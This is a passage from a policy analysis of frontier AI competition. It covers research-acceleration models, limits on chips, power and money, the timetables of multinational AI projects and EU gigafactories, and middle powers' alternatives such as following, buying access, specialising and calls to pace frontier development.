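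Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point by spreading the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff had reported from AI evenly over 16 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scored that many points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when the company introduced its coding agent. The researchers think the fourfold figure is too high, which would put the true gain further below the threshold, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

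The 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, however, depends on the assumed growth rate of efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold increase a year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold. Using the tenfold figure and leaving the other inputs unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% they calculated. Their result is therefore weak evidence that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun.

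Tadepalli argues that the feedback needs two kinds of progress. AI has to become able to do a larger share of research tasks, or human researchers will hold up the rest. It also has to do more work per unit of computation, because otherwise a fixed supply of chips has to cover more and more tasks. For each kind, he estimates how many doublings of progress come from one doubling of research effort, and the feedback requires both numbers to exceed one. His central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

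Acceleration was self-sustaining in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that this figure is not a probability, because he chose the input ranges to cover published estimates that disagree widely. When he sorted the simulations by how fast efficiency grew, the share with self-sustaining acceleration was zero in the slowest fifth and 85% in the fastest.

Both papers model a single frontier, so their results apply only indirectly to the gap between a leader and a follower. Cunningham and colleagues warn, however, that small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power. In Tadepalli's model, a follower would have two disadvantages. Its weaker models could do fewer research tasks, and its smaller supply of chips could run fewer copies of them. Access to the leader's model would remove only the first.

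Feedback can hurt followers even if it doesn't sustain itself. If AI assistance permanently cut the leader's doubling time by a quarter and left the follower's unchanged, the lag would eventually grow by about three months a year. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that something like this may already be happening, although a follower with good coding agents could get part of the same benefit.

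### Limits on chips, power, money and data

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues expected limits on computation to slow the horizon's growth somewhat, and they expected AI's help with research to speed it up once horizons reached tens of hours. Horizons are now roughly that long, but it is still unclear which effect will be stronger.

Whitfill and colleagues' method implies that if computation grew twofold a year instead of 4.5-fold, a doubling time of 100 days would become about 217. A follower 300 days behind that could keep doubling every 100 days would catch up in about 560 days. Whitfill and colleagues also applied their method to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. This moved the forecast date for a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033 at 50% success, and by seven years at 80%. Those dates already look too late, because horizons in 2026 have been well above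 what the forecast's seven-month doubling time implies.

That forecast assumes that computation, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. Tadepalli's model assumes nearly the opposite and leaves out the computation that experiments need. The best evidence on the question, from Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, is mixed. They found that labour could replace computation fairly easily when they counted all research computation, but not at all when they counted only experiments at the scale of frontier models. If the second result is right, a limit on chips would slow even a leader with an enormous number of AI researchers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes a similar point about hardware, since manufacturing better chips involves physical steps that no amount of AI can speed up indefinitely.

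A chip shortage would not necessarily help a late starter. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that AI chips used 9% of the output of TSMC's N3 manufacturing process in 2025, and that this share is projected to reach 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. Soon after that, AI chip production can no longer grow by displacing other customers, and new factories take time to build. But Nvidia and the large cloud companies have multi-year contracts with TSMC and the memory makers, so a newcomer would be competing for whatever is left.

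Limits on power and land are more local. In the United States, opposition from residents led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues cite. If such cancellations continued, a country with spare electricity and quick permits could gain on the leaders, provided it could get the chips.

A shortage of money would probably help followers most, because the leader has to pay for the largest training run. The cost of training a frontier model has risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate it rises 14-fold in three years and 80-fold in five. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare the leaders to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI put its revenue into staying ahead and needed rescuing by 1980. However, better models also bring in revenue that pays for more chips,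 which favours the leaders as long as it continues.

A shortage of data could narrow or widen the gap between the leader and a late starter. Some researchers think most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, including better filtering and new material for training models after their initial training. Better filtering is mostly a one-time gain, and a follower can repeat it once the technique is known. But developers can keep making good new training tasks, and they don't have to publish them. If AI systems learn to design such tasks well, the leader's stronger models will produce better training material, and the shortage will ease for the leader first.

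## Joint projects between countries: timetables and the argument that they are too slow

A slowdown among the leaders would help a late starter only if it were ready to take advantage. The case against joint projects is that several governments acting together would not be ready in time. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The length of tasks that frontier models can complete doubles every few months.
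2. Several governments need years to agree on a project, fund it, choose its sites and build it.
3. Once the project is running, nothing lets it improve faster than the leaders.
4. Therefore its first model will arrive too far behind to compete.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A project that can begin with published methods and an open-weight model starts some months behind the frontier, whatever year it opens. Each year of negotiation adds a year of lag only if the project has to work out every step for itself.

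The people who come closest to arguing that joint projects are too slow mostly want governments to do more. *AI Preparedness*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, tests twenty policies against five possible futures. In the fastest, AI systems automate their own research, and CFG warns that Europe's capabilities "cannot be built fast enough to keep up with rapid AI progress" and must already exist. Leicht (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, complains more bluntly in *The Moonshot* that EU institutions turn large ambitions into underfunded basic research, which would produce its first results after American superintelligence was already in use. But he is criticizing timid projects, and thinks a big enough one could reach the frontier.

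Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) also warn in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that the opportunity is closing, and conclude that countries should start now.

### How long earlier joint projects took

Supporters of a joint AI project often cite CERN (the European particle-physics laboratory), Airbus, the Human Genome Project and ITER (an experimental fusion reactor in France). By the commonly cited dates, their timetables were very different:

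| Project | Talks began | Agreement or launch | First working result | Launch to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | 1967 | 1969 | First flight of the A300, 1972 | 3 years |
| CERN | 1950 | 1953 | First accelerator, 1957 | 4 years |
| Human Genome Project | 1985 | 1990 | Draft genome, 2000 | 10 years |
| ITER | 1985 | 2006 | Research operations, planned for 2034 | 28 years |

These dates support the premise that joint projects take years. Even Airbus needed five, counting from the first talks. But the dates don't show that the number of governments was the main reason the projects took so long. Boeing, a single company, took nearly three years from the first order for its 747 to the first flight, so Airbus was not much slower once it had started. ITER's engineers are building a type of reactor that nobody has built at that size before, which would be slow in a single country too.

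In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) blame part of ITER's delay on wavering political and financial commitments. They say the same of Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, where member states disagreed and budgets repeatedly ran short. Having many governments involved does cause delays of this kind.

CERN's history also counts against the premise that a latecomer can't improve faster than the leaders. In 1952, physicists planning its main accelerator visited Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States and learned of a new way to focus particle beams. They then replaced their design with a much more powerful one. The new accelerator started up in late 1959 and was the most powerful in the world until Brookhaven's overtook it the following year.

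Brookhaven's physicists, however, shared the idea freely, while today's leading AI developers keep their best methods secret. Accelerators also took most of a decade to build, so the leader could not bring out several new generations while others caught up. The comparison with Airbus has a similar weakness. An airliner that arrives three years late can still sell, because airlines buy the same type of aircraft for decades, whereas a frontier AI model has usually lost its lead within months.

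Abecassis and colleagues accept that joint projects in their usual form are too slow for AI. In a note to their proposal, they write that the precedents would need significant changes to achieve the speed that AI requires. Their case therefore depends on whether a new form of joint project would be faster.

### The EU's AI gigafactories

The EU's AI gigafactories, large data centres that will sell computing time, are a current test of how fast European governments can build AI infrastructure together. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, the European Commission announced the plan in February 2025, and an informal call for interest drew 77 proposals. The formal call for tenders opened on 30 July 2026, for up to four medium-sized sites and three larger ones.

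Changing the law took up part of that 17-month wait, because ministers first had to extend the mandate of EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing body (EUbusiness, *EU Council paves way for the creation of AI gigafactories*, January 2026). Many governments can agree quickly when a procedure exists and they give up nothing by agreeing. According to a Council of the EU document, officials asked national delegations on 17 December 2025 whether they objected to bringing the new regulation into force early, and none had objected by the deadline two days later.

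Bids for Europe's AI gigafactories were due on 12 November 2026. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that Brussels had moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids. The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since bidders often wait until the last few days.

On 5 November the organisers moved the deadline for the medium-sized sites again, to 4 February 2027. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), member states needed time to finish their national budget procedures and commit money. Anyone who had already bid for either size of site had to resubmit for technical reasons. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports a later extension for the larger sites, to 30 December,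 to give bidders more time to prepare.

The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027, with construction starting that year. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that the sites must start operating within 18 months of the contracts being signed. If the contracts are signed in mid-2027, the sites should open by the end of 2028, 46 months after the announcement. About 28 of those months would have passed before the signing.

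The money is also less certain than the headline figure of €30 billion suggests. Up to €10 billion is public, and the Commission hopes private investors will provide the rest. But Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the EU's firm commitment at only about €1 billion, which member states should match. This fits the first phase of the call, in which four sites can receive up to €100 million each from the EU and three up to €200 million each, or €1 billion in all. The other €4 billion of EU money would come in the second phase and depends on the EU's next long-term budget.

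These changes weaken the proposal by Abecassis and colleagues, which counted on the gigafactories for much of its computing power. In November 2025 they expected five sites with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, and valued the EU's commitments to AI computing at over €20 billion. A year later, construction has not begun. According to Agence Europe, the medium-sized sites need only 25,000 advanced processors in their first phase and 75,000 in their second.

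The EuroHPC JU (2026) launch notice describes the gigafactories as a service for public and private users, who could train frontier models on them or run much smaller jobs. For a full joint AI project, the governments would still have to agree to reserve the machines for one shared model, choose who would build it and pay for the staff.

### Which delays come from having many governments

Construction itself can be fast. Leicht points out that Germany, normally slow to build infrastructure, built terminals for importing liquefied natural gas within ten months during the 2022 gas shortage. xAI says that in 2024 it built its first Colossus cluster, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days.

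Both builders used what already existed, with Germany leasing ships to serve as floating terminals and xAI moving into an empty factory in Memphis. Each project also had a single authority in charge that already wanted it. The two cases show how fast construction can go after a decision, but not how long several governments need to reach one.

The causes of delay in the gigafactories and earlier projects can be divided by whether a country building alone would face them too:

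| Cause of delay | Example | Would one country face it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing shared rules | The amended EuroHPC regulation | Usually not |
| Disputes over who pays | Galileo | No |
| Approving budgets | Nine more weeks for medium-sized gigafactories | Yes, but only one budget |
| Preparing bids | The later deadline for larger gigafactories | Yes, if it holds a tender |
| Buying scarce chips | Limited supply from Nvidia | Yes |
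| Construction and power | Up to 18 months for a gigafactory | Yes |

By this division, most of the wait before the gigafactory contracts comes from public decision-making, and a good part of that comes from involving many governments. A project with fewer governments could therefore start perhaps a year or two sooner, but it would still need about the same 18 months for construction.

A national project might start sooner than a joint one but then run out of money. Leicht thinks no single middle power could afford a frontier programme or withstand American pressure to abandon it. Mistral fell well short of the frontier even though it did not have to wait for a treaty.

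Leicht's worry about pressure is mainly about chips. He told the podcast host Reed (2026) that a joint project would need about three million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, more than anyone could simply buy at the moment. The US government could also block their export. Leicht wrote *The Moonshot* days after Washington's restrictions led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5, and he doubts that a government so worried about one model would help foreigners build another.

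His answer is a "coercion shield": if Washington cut off chip supplies, the members would withhold things the American industry needs, such as the lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. This threat is more credible from a bloc than from one country, so involving many governments could save time here. Leicht calls it a highly risky bet because it uses up the members' best leverage. The gigafactory programme has taken a friendlier route. After a trade deal with the United States, the Commission signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. The letters are not firm orders, and a later export ban could override them.

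### Two plans with very different prices

Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 researchers and policy specialists that includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, propose that middle powers, which they call bridge powers, pool computing power, talent and data. Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative hosts the proposal. The computing power would come from public supercomputers, such as Germany's Jupiter with 24,000 chips, and from the gigafactories. Members would share the cost of cleaning data and paying experts to label it, and might add data from their governments and industries.

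On talent, they count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. That includes, for example, a French researcher who has spent a whole career in California, so the figure shows how many people such a project could approach, but not how many would come. Qian's figures on researchers of Chinese origin in the United States, most of whom stayed, suggest that going home is uncommon.

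Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run of 2028 will cost $6.6 billion and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. They started from xAI's costs in 2025, $480 million for training Grok 4 and $3 billion for a cluster, and extended past trends:

training run = $0.48 billion × 2.4³ = $6.6 billion

cluster = $3 billion × 1.9³ = $20.6 billion

Both figures are very uncertain. The same trend gives $1.15 billion for the leading run of 2026, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted $5 billion to $10 billion.

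Leicht's plan would cost about $500 billion over four years. He would begin with the EU, Canada and Australia, because he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. He expects a basic model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first computing clusters starting up. If things go well, a frontier model could follow within two years of the project's launch. xAI took about that long to reach the frontier, so the estimate is not absurd, but it leaves out the time governments would need to agree to launch the project.

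Most of the money would go on computing:

| Item in Leicht's plan | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit political opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Temporary computing until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy and electricity grids | $13 billion |
| Use of foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |
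| Total | $486–511 billion |

The payments to limit opposition include subsidies for electricity bills and money for regions that host data centres. Leicht describes the whole package as effectively bribes. Staff would be expensive because the project could not offer shares that might rise sharply in value, so it would have to match American pay in cash and compensate new employees for the shares they gave up by leaving their old jobs.

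Leicht's total is about 76 times the $6.6 billion training run, but the $6.6 billion covers only the chips and electricity for a single run. It leaves out salaries and experiments, and Abecassis and colleagues note that a leading developer may do several such runs a year. If final runs take 10% of research computation, as in the estimate for OpenAI, a $6.6 billion run implies about $66 billion of research computing in total.

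The cluster is a better comparison, but Leicht's hardware still costs 13 to 15 times as much. His figures work out at $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, including the data centre. At that price, $20.6 billion would buy a little over 200,000 chips, compared with the three million he wants. He guesses that one major American developer already plans to install three million, and he thinks the project would need that many to run experiments, train models and operate its own coding agents. The seven gigafactories would have about 600,000 chips in total if all were built to the minimum size for their second phase.

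The remaining $211 billion in Leicht's plan pays for things that the other two figures leave out, such as staff, company purchases and political support. Abecassis and colleagues give no budget for a full programme, so their numbers are not evidence that one would be cheap. They say that keeping up with the frontier would probably take significantly more investment. Leicht admits that his chip and data-centre figures could be off by a lot, and claims only that they are the right order of magnitude.

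The plans also differ on how to compete. Leicht wants to copy the leaders' approach at the leaders' scale, because it is the only one known to work. Abecassis and colleagues think good choices about research could make up for a smaller scale.

Leicht expects each six months of delay to add about $100 billion to the cost of catching up, according to the published summary of his interview with Reed. If governments took 28 months to sign contracts, as the gigafactory programme probably will, the cost would nearly double. On this view, catching up would still be possible after a slow agreement, but the higher cost would make agreement harder to reach.

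Leicht doubts that finance ministries would pay. The project has no clear customers, the United States could obstruct it, and voters might turn against it. He told Reed that the G7 countries without the United States could afford $500 billion, but that probably no treasury would happily buy its share today.

### Would a company be faster?

Defenders of joint projects answer the premise that governments are too slow mainly by arguing that a project needn't work like an intergovernmental agency. Leicht proposes something close to a private company, whose founders would decide what to research and whom to hire. Each member government would appoint a senior "project czar" to handle relations with the company, but the czars would have no part in technical work. Most of the money would be committed in advance, in a form that a departing member could not take back.

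Abecassis and colleagues want member states to supervise the project while appointed managers run it. Tan and colleagues propose a "Public AI Company" that would combine existing companies and national laboratories from several countries. They model it on Airbus, because Airbus was set up to sell a product. They reject research consortia and proposals for a "CERN for AI", which they think have the wrong incentives for making products and too little access to capital.

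CFG, by contrast, recommends a CERN for AI, a jointly governed institution with enough computing power to train frontier models and study their safety. But CFG lists it under long-term positioning and says it would depend on special zones where developers could quickly get permits for data centres. If AI automates its own research as quickly as in CFG's fastest scenario, such an institution would probably come too late by CFG's own reasoning.

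A company-like structure should prevent some of the delays that Galileo suffered, because managers would not have to consult every government on each decision. It would do less to speed up the founding agreement, since governments would first have to settle what the company could do, who would own it and where it would be. Leicht expects difficult negotiations over its location. Governments would also have a reason to bargain harder before paying money they can't take back. His coalition has only three members, but one of them is the European Union, which is made up of 27 countries.

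Dividing the work between countries is another source of friction. Tan and colleagues praise Airbus for how it did this, with wings from Britain, fuselages from Germany and tail sections from Spain. But they advise against permanent national quotas for AI, because governments will want to favour their own companies. Leicht expects some finance ministries to insist on local data centres. Both plans therefore depend on governments accepting less control over the money than they usually demand.

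Tan and colleagues suggest avoiding a slow start by beginning before the governments have agreed. Two laboratories and a team of ten could build a first product in three months without approval from political leaders, using open models and about 100,000 chip-hours of computing, for roughly $150,000. This would test whether the partners work well together and would have something running while negotiations continued. But the first Colossus cluster could supply 100,000 chip-hours in an hour, so the team could not get far towards the frontier until the finance ministries agreed to pay.

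This reply weakens the premise but doesn't refute it. Good management could shorten the time a project takes after countries agree to it, and starting small could make use of the years before the agreement. But countries would still have to wait for large sums of public money, and that wait has already delayed the gigafactories, which are much cheaper.

### Research that needs less computation

Abecassis and colleagues also challenge the premise that a joint project has no way to improve faster than the leaders. They argue that larger models and more data may not be enough for further progress, and that the project could concentrate on new methods, particularly for reasoning and reliability. Their examples of doing more with fewer resources are DeepSeek and Mistral, whose models they describe as below the frontier but comparable to it. A shorter defence of the plan, *Can mid-sized economies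 come together to build frontier AI?*, describes the models as comparable to the leading ones without saying that they are below the frontier.

The measured lags of both companies are evidence that a late starter can catch up most of the way. That undermines the idea that every year of negotiation adds a year of lag, but it doesn't show that a joint project could close the remaining gap or take the lead.

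Leicht considers new methods worth pursuing on the side but a poor basis for a whole project. He argues that if a better approach exists, a leading developer with more chips and researchers is likely to find it first. The leaders could also adopt a rival's discovery and run it on far more chips if the rival published it or an employee left with it.

His argument is less convincing for research that the leaders neglect. A company that earns its money from chatbots and coding tools may not put its best people on systems that a court or hospital could audit. A joint project could plausibly lead in such a field without matching the leaders' spending. But it would be ahead in only one kind of AI, which would not disprove the premise about general capability.

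Leicht adds a reason why a late project could fall further behind. Coding agents already do much of the technical work inside leading companies, and Anthropic limits the use of its strongest models for building rival ones. A new project would have to rent American agents until it had good ones of its own. Leicht budgets $3 billion for renting them over the first 18 months and hopes that at least one American company would sell access. If none did, even excellent researchers would work more slowly than their competitors, and the project would be more likely to fall further behind than xAI or DeepSeek were.

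### Is second place worth having?

The remaining replies are that the project might arrive behind the leaders without being a failure. Abecassis and colleagues list aims that don't require first place, such as guaranteed access, models that governments can trust with sensitive work, and more influence in negotiations over AI rules. Without shareholders, the project could also ignore short-term profit and market share.

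This reply works for members that only need a good-enough model that nobody abroad could switch off, but much less well for those that fear a rival's cyberattacks.

Abecassis and colleagues are inconsistent about how close to the frontier the partnership must get. They write that it need not dominate the frontier to have influence, but also that only frontier-competitive models would reduce the dependence and weakness they want to address. If the second claim is right, a partnership that arrived well behind the frontier would fail at its main purpose. Leicht also takes the stricter view, and thinks a project that misses the frontier is not worth pursuing as an answer to American control of the best models, even if it is useful in other ways.

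Their other reply is that the investment is "not all-or-nothing". Even an unsuccessful project would train researchers, attract people from abroad, collect data and leave behind computing infrastructure. Members could use that infrastructure for national priorities if AI progress stalled, and would be glad to have started early if progress continued.

Some of this value is real. xAI, which Leicht cites as a company struggling near the frontier, now rents its Colossus cluster to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. A failed joint project could also rent out its data centres, if it did so before newer chips made them much less valuable. Improvements to the electricity grid would last far longer. But most of the $65 billion for staff and $80 billion for political support would be gone.

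Partial success is therefore a good argument for building data centres and hiring researchers, but a weaker one for building a joint frontier model. A group of governments that mainly wanted trained people, better data and spare computing power could pay for those directly, for a small fraction of $500 billion.

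## Alternatives to a joint project: following, buying access, specialising, slowing the frontier

A government that decides against a joint frontier model still needs a source of good AI. It could support a domestic developer that stays a few months behind the leaders, buy access to the leaders' models, or specialise in something the leaders need. It could also back efforts to slow the frontier. A short doubling time weakens some of these options much more than others.

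### Leicht's case against following

Leicht thinks a fast follower, which aims to stay a short, steady lag behind the frontier, solves the wrong problem. He argues that if the US government keeps the best models for itself and a few favoured buyers, a country that needs those models gains little from having the second-best, and its developers can no longer see the models they are trying to imitate. If anyone can buy the best models, importing them is cheaper than building worse ones, and the country should spend its money on putting AI to use.

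But access could also be unreliable or partial. The leaders' models might be on sale for years and then be withdrawn for a month, or permanently. A country could import them while it can and keep a domestic developer in case it loses access. Governments might also restrict only the most dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. A follower would then be little help against cyberattacks, as Leicht says, but importing would still work for nearly everything else.

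The dilemma also depends on how far a follower would fall behind if it could no longer learn from the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates this for China, using work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The leading US companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that Chinese developers make up half of that gap through distillation. ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from the leaders at all.

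The evidence on distillation is scarce, as ChinaTalk admits, and a middle power with fewer chips than China would presumably fall further back. But the estimate shows how much the doubling time matters. Closing the frontier would raise the leaders' advantage in task length from about fourfold to 17-fold if the frontier's time horizon doubles every 100 days, but only from twofold to fourfold if it doubles every 200 days.

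Part of this closure may already have begun. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. But these defences mainly hide a model's reasoning. A developer who uses Claude for programming can still see what it does, including the files it edits and the tests it runs, and followers can train on those actions.

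Abecassis and colleagues have other objections to following and to relying on open-weight models. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits most military uses, and the owner of a closed model can withdraw it. They expect security agencies to press developers not to publish models that could help build weapons, which would widen the gap. They also argue that following gets more expensive, because the leaders reinvest their profits, the follower needs constant subsidies, and every business that uses a weaker model loses some efficiency.

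The objection about closed releases is the most serious, because followers have learned so much from published models. A country that trains its own model can avoid Meta's licence. The argument about subsidies applies at least as much to a joint project, which would cost far more.

Abecassis and colleagues also give two figures for how far open models trail closed ones. They put the lag at more than six months in a table comparing national strategies, but later write that some open models are only three months behind in certain capabilities. If the horizon doubles every hundred days, the leaders' horizon would be 3.5 times as long as the follower's with a six-month lag, but 1.9 times as long with a three-month lag. The lags measured in 2026 make six months the safer assumption for planning.

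### What a follower is good for

Leicht concedes that followers have some uses. They weaken American developers' bargaining position a little, and they give governments private, secure models for work that doesn't need the frontier. A government or company can also train these models further on confidential data without showing an American supplier what it is doing. He thinks governments should encourage followers through ordinary economic policy if they can, but shouldn't organise a large joint project around one.

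The bargaining power comes partly from price. The consultancy BCG (2026) puts the cost of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at $1.71 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), compared with $11.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A ministry with millions of routine documents can use that difference when it negotiates with OpenAI. But the ministry doesn't need a domestic follower to get the discount, because Kimi is an open-weight model that the ministry could run on its own machines.

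A domestic follower therefore has to offer something that a downloaded Chinese model can't, such as training that its own government can inspect or better support for local languages. Domyn, a company in Milan, says its Europa model will support all 24 official EU languages. Japan's Sakana AI has taken a cheaper route with Fugu Ultra, a system that switches between publicly available models. Axios reports that the company advertises it as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Fugu Ultra reduces dependence on any one supplier, but it would perform worse if all the strong models became unavailable at once.

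A hundred-day doubling time helps a follower with work that has a fixed standard but hurts it in contests with a rival. Both effects are weaker if the doubling time is 200 days or is getting longer.

### Exchanging sites, money and supplies for access

A country that buys access can use the best models on sale without a lag, however fast capability doubles, but only for as long as the seller keeps supplying them. A guarantee of supply is hard to get. Chatham House, a London think tank, suggests that countries trade things the leaders want, such as energy, data-centre sites, capital or specialised components.

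Its main example is the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which became the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme led by OpenAI, by offering money and energy. In return it got a place in the US data-centre system and access to advanced models. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht also credits the UAE with getting the rules changed. The Biden administration had sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports, and the Trump administration scrapped the system largely because it stood in the way of a deal with the UAE. Leicht complains that most middle powers barely noticed the tiers, although these would have decided how many chips they could import.

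Leicht would rather countries signed such deals with companies than with the US government, because an unrelated dispute can easily wreck a treaty. A country would host data centres for an American developer, which would promise to sell the country any model it sells in the United States. If the US government later tried to cut the country off, the developer would lobby for an exemption to protect its own investment.

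A contract to buy access has to cover future models. If it covered only today's best model, the buyer would be far behind within a year with capability doubling every 100 days, and somewhat less far behind with it doubling every 200 days.

Chatham House warns that a junior partner, besides providing land and electricity, may have to accept the larger country's standards and give up technology from that country's rival. The partner also has few options if the larger country's priorities change. Leicht had warned in *The Awareness Gap* that the United States could one day make continued access to its models conditional, though he thought the Trump administration was not very inclined to do so.

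### The cut-off of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the US Commerce Department banned all foreign nationals from using either model. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the ban included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

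The order gave no specific reason, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the order was unnecessary, but if its tests are right, the order kept very little from foreign users.

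The controls lasted 18 days. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored general access on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the gap at two weeks, while The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* puts it at roughly three. The Next Web adds that Anthropic first agreed to a set of security commitments. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5 than the first American organisations did.

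The episode showed that a contract with a company can't guarantee access if the company's own government decides to block it. Being an ally made no difference either. Leicht thinks Washington barely considered the effect on other countries, which he calls "mere collateral damage" of a domestic security decision. That is arguably worse for those countries than a deliberate threat, because there was no demand they could meet or negotiate over.

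It also showed some limits to the danger. Foreign customers lost Anthropic's newest model but could still use its other models, including the one before it. OpenAI's models were unaffected, so a country that buys from several suppliers, as Chatham House says Japan does, could have switched. Switching would not have helped if the order had covered every American developer.

American customers had lost access to the models too, which probably increased the pressure for a quick settlement. The next cut-off could be more selective. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. If developers could do this reliably, the government could cut off only foreigners, and few Americans would have a reason to complain.

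A short loss of access does little lasting damage, even at a doubling time of 100 days. When access resumes, the buyer returns to the public frontier, whereas a developer that stops work for 18 days stays 18 days further behind. During a long interruption, the loss depends on the buyer's best substitute. With an open-weight model four months behind the leaders, the buyer's horizon would be less than half as long as theirs at a doubling time of 100 days, and about two thirds as long at 200. Buying access therefore works best for a country that also has the data centres and staff to run open-weight models if it loses access.

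### Specialising in what the leaders need

A country is less likely to lose access if cutting it off would hurt the leaders. The Netherlands has this protection through ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan has it through the chip manufacturer TSMC. Chatham House advises countries to look for one or two such strengths and give themselves the power to block foreign takeovers. It considers Google's purchase of the British company DeepMind in 2014, for over $500 million, a major strategic loss for the UK.

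Few countries can acquire this kind of position quickly. TSMC has been in business since 1987, and nobody knows which companies will matter as much in the 2030s. Countries that already have such a position may even benefit from faster AI progress, since competing developers need more chips. They would also benefit from a slowdown caused by a chip shortage, but one caused by limits on training could reduce demand.

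Threatening to withhold supplies gives a country limited leverage. If ASML stopped delivering machines, factories would eventually make fewer chips than planned, but the chips already in data centres would keep working. If frontier capability doubles every hundred days, it could double several times before the leaders felt the shortage. ASML would lose sales immediately, which is one reason Leicht calls controls on its machines a desperation move. A credible promise to keep supplying the machines in exchange for access is probably more useful than the threat.

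Abecassis and colleagues suggest specialising in AI that banks, hospitals and other regulated users can trust. They argue that such users need reliable models they can control, and that countries with strong courts and data-protection laws are well placed to supply them. Specialising in this way doesn't require a frontier model, and approval procedures are slow enough that it would matter fairly little whether capability doubles every 100 days or every 200. But American developers want these customers too. Anthropic has announced partnerships with the technology-services companies TCS and DXC to bring Claude to regulated industries. A European supplier's best advantage is that Washington would find it harder to cut off its customers' access, provided its product wasn't built on an American model.

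The riskiest kind of specialisation is a bet on a different technical method. Leicht's examples are LawZero, the nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, and Yann LeCun's company AMI. The value of a success depends on the doubling time. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, a method that gives the same results with a tenth of the computation adds about 1.5 doublings to the time horizon. If the horizon doubles every 100 days, a follower that was seven months behind would still be about two months behind after adopting such a method. If it doubles every 200 days, the follower would be nearly three months ahead until the leaders learned the method.

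### Calls to slow the frontier

The remaining option is to change the doubling time. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability, and recommends that the United States consider starting alone.

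In September Anthropic's chief executive joined the call. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, although progress would "still seem fast". White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed him, but policymakers' reactions were mixed.

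By early December there were several competing proposals, but no common limit was in force:

- Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of computing power that a company spends on making its models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.
- Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that developers agree not to pass certain limits until they can better understand and monitor their models. The limits would depend partly on how well a model predicts text. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he named no initial limit or starting date.
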